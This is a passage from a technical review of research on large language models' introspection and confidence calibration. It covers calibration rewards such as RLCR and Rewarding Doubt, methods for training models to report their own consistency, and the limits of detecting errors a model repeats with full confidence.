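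A model can have information about its internal state that it fails to report, as experiments with injected concepts show. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found features in Gemma 3 27B that promote "No" as the default answer when the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought. Other features respond to the injection and suppress that default. At one injection strength, the model detected 10.8% of injections. After the researchers removed the direction in its hidden states associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, while false reports rose only from 0% to 7.3%. In another test, they trained a single vector and added it on every trial, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false reports. Because this vector is the same on every trial, it can't indicate which trials contain an injection.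 That information must already have been in the network, hidden by the model's bias toward answering "No".

Post-training had also made the reports informative. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and about as often on trials with one. OLMo 3.1 32B, which the team could test at each stage of training, began to tell the two kinds of trial apart only after training on preferences between pairs of answers; training on example answers was not enough. Here preference training both created a usable report and set the threshold for giving it too high, whereas the stylistic explanation usually treats such training as distorting an accurate signal.

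Models differ in how biased their confidence ratings are and in how well those ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues' version of Llama 3 8B gave badly biased and close to uninformative ratings even before reinforcement learning. Gemma 3 27B's ratings ranked its answers almost as well as its token probability did. Recalibration could correct most of Gemma's error, but it would do little to distinguish Llama's right answers from its wrong ones.

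## Training models to report their internal confidence

Training can help test whether an overconfident model has access to its own uncertainty but has learned to sound sure, or lacks that access. If it has access, a little training on honest reports should make its confidence more accurate, even on subjects the training didn't cover. If it doesn't, training can still teach it which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, but that would help mainly on similar questions. The test is imperfect because some signs of difficulty, such as an unfamiliar name, carry over from one subject to another.

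### A reward that makes honest confidence optimal

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is proper, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built it into a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model answers a question, states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

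reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose "14 March" has a 40% chance of being right. If the model states 95%, it receives 0.9975 when the date is right and −0.9025 when it is wrong, an average of about −0.14. If it states 40%, it receives 0.64 or −0.16, an average of 0.16. With p as the chance of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears only when the model states exactly p, so honest reporting earns the highest reward. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Training does not require measuring p, because the answer key is enough to score the model's output.

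Without the y at the start of the reward, a model could name an impossible date, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest "14 March" would lose 0.24 on average. With the y, the impossible date earns 0 and the honest answer averages 0.16. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another proper rule, can bring the problem back because its penalties have no limit. Under that rule, the honest answer would average −0.27 even with the y, which is less than the impossible date's 0. Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward had a different fault, since it was always highest when the model stated 0% or 100% confidence.

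### Results in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with the logarithmic score. They avoided the score's problem by keeping each answer fixed and training only the confidence rating, from 0 to 10, that followed it.

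| Method and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA (trained on) | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| RLCR, average of six other sets | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA (trained on) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Rewarding Doubt, medical exam questions | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Rewarding Doubt, common sense | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

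Calibration was nearly perfect on the training subject and much worse elsewhere. Discrimination fell less, and hardly at all in RLCR. So some of what the models learned about which answers to doubt applied to new subjects, but their level of confidence was fitted mostly to the training set.

The models could still have learned to rely on cues in the text. Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, and a careful reader can see that evidence is missing. But that cue doesn't help with trivia questions that have no supporting paragraphs, so it can't explain all of the transfer. Transfer was weaker when the researchers trained the models on maths instead, with an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects.

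The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone, it reached 63% accuracy on HotpotQA with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. When prompted to analyse its uncertainty first, this model still had an ECE of 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

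Rewarding Doubt also did better than a separate probe. On TriviaQA, a trained probe was about as well calibrated as the model's confidence ratings after training, but it was worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.82). On the medical and common-sense questions, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.55 and 0.54, below the ratings in both cases. The ratings therefore drew on something more general than the probe had found. However, they required considerable training, with each run lasting seven days on one graphics processor.

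Reinforcement learning can reward only the ratings a model actually writes, so a model that always writes 95% never learns that 40% would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes to fix this by first training the model on examples that widen the range of its ratings. *ConfTuner* (2025) avoids the problem by using the probabilities of all the possible ratings at once. It calculates the Brier penalty for each rating and averages the penalties, weighting each by the probability the model gives that rating. When 40% is the better rating, moving probability to it from 95% lowers the average penalty immediately, even if the model would almost never have written 40%. ConfTuner ranked answers better than ADVICE did for two of three models on TriviaQA.

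### Training towards the model's own signals

Some methods measure an internal signal of uncertainty and then train the model to report it. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model to match its hedges to how much its own answers vary. Rewards based on whether answers are correct don't specify which internal signal the model should use.

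In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) use a method called CogAlign to train models to report a target they call cognitive confidence. To calculate it, they sample ten answers to each question, grade them, and group the wrong ones by meaning. If some answers are right, the target is the share of right answers plus up to a quarter of the share of wrong answers, with more added when the wrong answers are scattered. If none are right, the target is between 0% and 25%, and is higher when the wrong answers agree.

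In the organist example, four samples give 14 March and the other six each give a different date. The target is 52% if 14 March is the true date and 6% if none of the dates is true. The model behaves identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the answer key. Ten identical answers get a target of 100% if they are right and 25% if they are wrong. CogAlign therefore mixes the model's internal confidence with information that the model may be unable to detect.

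Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on trivia and common-sense questions and tested them on four other subjects. Averaged over those four, Llama's ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.07 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.06 and its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.69. Calibration transferred unusually well except on sports questions, where Llama still had an ECE of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for the team's own version of Rewarding Doubt.

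A further test compared questions that the model always got right with questions on which its answers were all wrong and varied widely. Before training, Llama rated its confidence at 9.9 out of 10 on the first group and 9.3 on the second. After training, the ratings were 9.1 and 5.4. This is good evidence that the model learned to express doubt when its answers vary, but the test left out questions on which it gives the same wrong answer every time.

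### A planned failure and an unplanned rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* is a useful check on these successes because Jon-Paul Cacioli filed the method and success criteria before collecting any evaluation data. Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give that answer and state the target confidence.

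The training failed. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 (95% interval for the change, −0.077 to −0.027), and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The share of answers to which the model gave near-maximum confidence rose from 97.7% to 98.4%. Under the plan's rules, this result meant stopping.

The filter had removed almost every example of doubt. Of the 1,107 questions it kept, the model had answered 963 correctly in all ten samples, so 87% of the training examples ended in "95%". The model could do well in training by always writing "95%", regardless of the question.

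Cacioli then repeated the experiment without the filter, which was not part of the plan. With all 2,000 questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from the first token's entropy. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the gain.

This only partly fixed the problem. The model now gave a confidence of 5% on about half of its answers and 95% on the other half, with almost nothing in between. It was right on 22% of the first group and 77% of the second, so its ratings separated more accurate answers from less accurate ones but were poorly calibrated. Its accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training, so its answers had changed along with its ratings.

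On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Measured accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but the trained model wrote its answers in a different format, which Cacioli needed a different program to read. Training on trivia is unlikely to have raised accuracy that much, so the change in format probably accounts for a good part of the increase.

Cacioli describes the result as compressing ten samples into one rating, and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal. That figure is misleading as a measure of what the model knew. The signal counts how many samples were correct, not how many agreed with each other, so computing it requires knowing the right answers.

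*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), which shares code with the Gemma study, gets its confidence values from a linear probe on the model's hidden states instead of from samples. The model learns to state these values through LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Kale also trained predictors to reproduce a probe's confidence, but without changing what the model writes. Steering can also make a rating follow a probe, but an outside program has to set the steering strength for each question.

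The study covered eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, whose stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99% before training. In all but one, probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88. After training, the stated confidence of models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion parameters, even a two-stage version of the method closed only 66% of the gap, and only when confidence was measured from the probabilities of the possible ratings instead of the written number. On two datasets not used in training, Natural Questions and PopQA, the AUROC was 0.76 and 0.83, respectively.

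Patching experiments suggest that training changed how information reaches the rating. Swapping hidden states at the position where the model states its confidence transferred about 90% of the effect in either direction, while patching the middle of the question had no effect. The paper describes the original fault as a "routing problem", meaning the signal existed but did not reach the rating.

That is plausible, but a model that copies a probe also copies its mistakes. The probe learned from right and wrong answers, so it may have learned to recognise obscure names. Natural Questions and PopQA also consist of short factual questions, like the trivia in the training data, so results on them don't show how well the method works on questions less like the training data.

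### What ten models learned

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, studied what models learn from such training. Ten open models had to predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and most had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Whole topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, appeared only in the test.

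They defined accuracy as the probability the model gives to the correct option. They compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Three invented cases with four options show how the two can differ:

| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on the correct option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
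| 0.97 on one wrong option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 on the correct option, 0.20 on each of the others | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the held-out topics. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the trained confidence came from a linear probe that Yax and colleagues trained together with LoRA weights, and the adapted models could no longer answer questions. The experiment therefore shows what a network can learn to predict about itself, as Kadavath and colleagues' work on P(IK) did, but it is only indirect evidence of what a chat model could learn to say.

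Although every model was trained to predict accuracy, many of the predictions followed consistency more closely. On unseen medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was high on many questions where it gave almost all its probability to a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the score for guessing. To predict an accuracy of 1%, the model would have to detect that its top-ranked option was wrong, and it would then presumably have ranked another option first.

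Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. The held-out topic there was easy multiplication, and the training data included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. Yax and colleagues suspected that this closeness made the difference, so they tested every model on every dataset. They subtracted the correlation with consistency from the correlation with accuracy, so a positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely:

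| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All the datasets | −0.13 |

A model trained on arithmetic predicted its accuracy on similar sums, but on medical questions its predictions followed consistency instead. Among individual questions, too, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more the prediction tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy (r = 0.49).

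The two abilities also developed at different times. The models' predictions began to follow consistency early in training and continued to do so on new topics. On the academic and medical questions, the predictions matched accuracy only later, and only for questions in the training set. The models had apparently learned how well they did on those questions, which an outsider could also have learned from the same list of results.

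Consistency is easy to calculate from the output probabilities, so a probe at the last layer might just have learned to read it from them. Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost vanished. The predictions still followed consistency on the other subjects. A usable signal of how concentrated the answer will be therefore exists, or is easy to create, well before the output.

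These results support parts of both explanations. When uncertainty appears as probability spread across several answers, it seems to be available to the network, and brief training is enough for the model to report it, even on unfamiliar subjects. The ability to identify confident errors comes from labeled examples and generalizes little beyond them.

### Whether the signal is the model's own

Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency "first-person metacognition" because the model uses information about its own state. They did not test whether another model could make the same predictions, so the trained models may only have learned which questions are hard for language models in general.

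Studies that make this comparison have found little advantage for self-knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, trained to predict whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly, was right 69.35% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 69.0% of the time. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that answer questions about images. Each model learned its overall accuracy from training on its own results, but it learned no more about which kinds of question were hard for it than it would have from another model's results. There was little more to learn, because the average accuracy of other models already identified the easier of two kinds of question in 94% to 98% of pairs.

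Both studies concerned correctness, so they don't rule out that models can access their own uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compared the confidence that Llama 3.1 8B stated with the spread of its probabilities when it answered the same question separately. The two matched better than chance in the pretrained model, and instruction tuning and LoRA fine-tuning each strengthened the match. A stricter test would train two models to predict how consistently one of them answers, and check whether that model predicts it better than the other does.

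Training may also teach a model something narrower than a general ability to report its uncertainty. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini either to rate its confidence in single answers or to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. The gains from each kind of training extended to new subjects, but the model improved on both tasks only when it was trained on both. If training had simply removed a habit of sounding sure, training on either task should have improved both.

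### Errors made with full internal confidence

A model that accurately reports how consistent its answers are can warn users about errors that vary between samples, but not about errors it repeats every time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them its samples all agree, and 60 of those answers are right. On the other 30 its samples disagree, and 6 answers are right. The best confidence it can report from agreement alone is 86% for the first group and 20% for the second. Those reports have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.81, which would be excellent by the standards of this research. A user who accepts only answers rated above 80% will see accuracy rise from 66% to 86%, but will still receive all ten unanimous errors, each rated 86%.

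The 86% figure is also specific to that set of questions. On a subject full of popular misconceptions, perhaps only 40 of the 70 unanimous answers (57%) would be right, so a rating of 86% would be 29 points too high. This may explain some of RLCR's calibration error on new subjects, although Damani and colleagues' results can't confirm it.

When a model answers a question wrongly, it is not rare for its other answers to the same question to all support the error. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three extra answers to each question. One model made nine errors, and all three extra answers supported the error in four of those cases. The other made eight errors, and all three extra answers supported the error in two.

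Yax and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind "may not be detectable from the inside", because a network can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Most of the evidence supports this, but there are exceptions. Orgad and colleagues' probes detected repeated wrong answers somewhat better than chance. In Meyer and colleagues' test, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than agreement between repeated samples did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79, without any extra training. The two models made only 17 errors between them, so the test needs to be repeated on a much larger scale. Still, it suggests that a confidence rating can sometimes catch an error that repeated sampling misses, and a model trained only to report its consistency would lose that ability.
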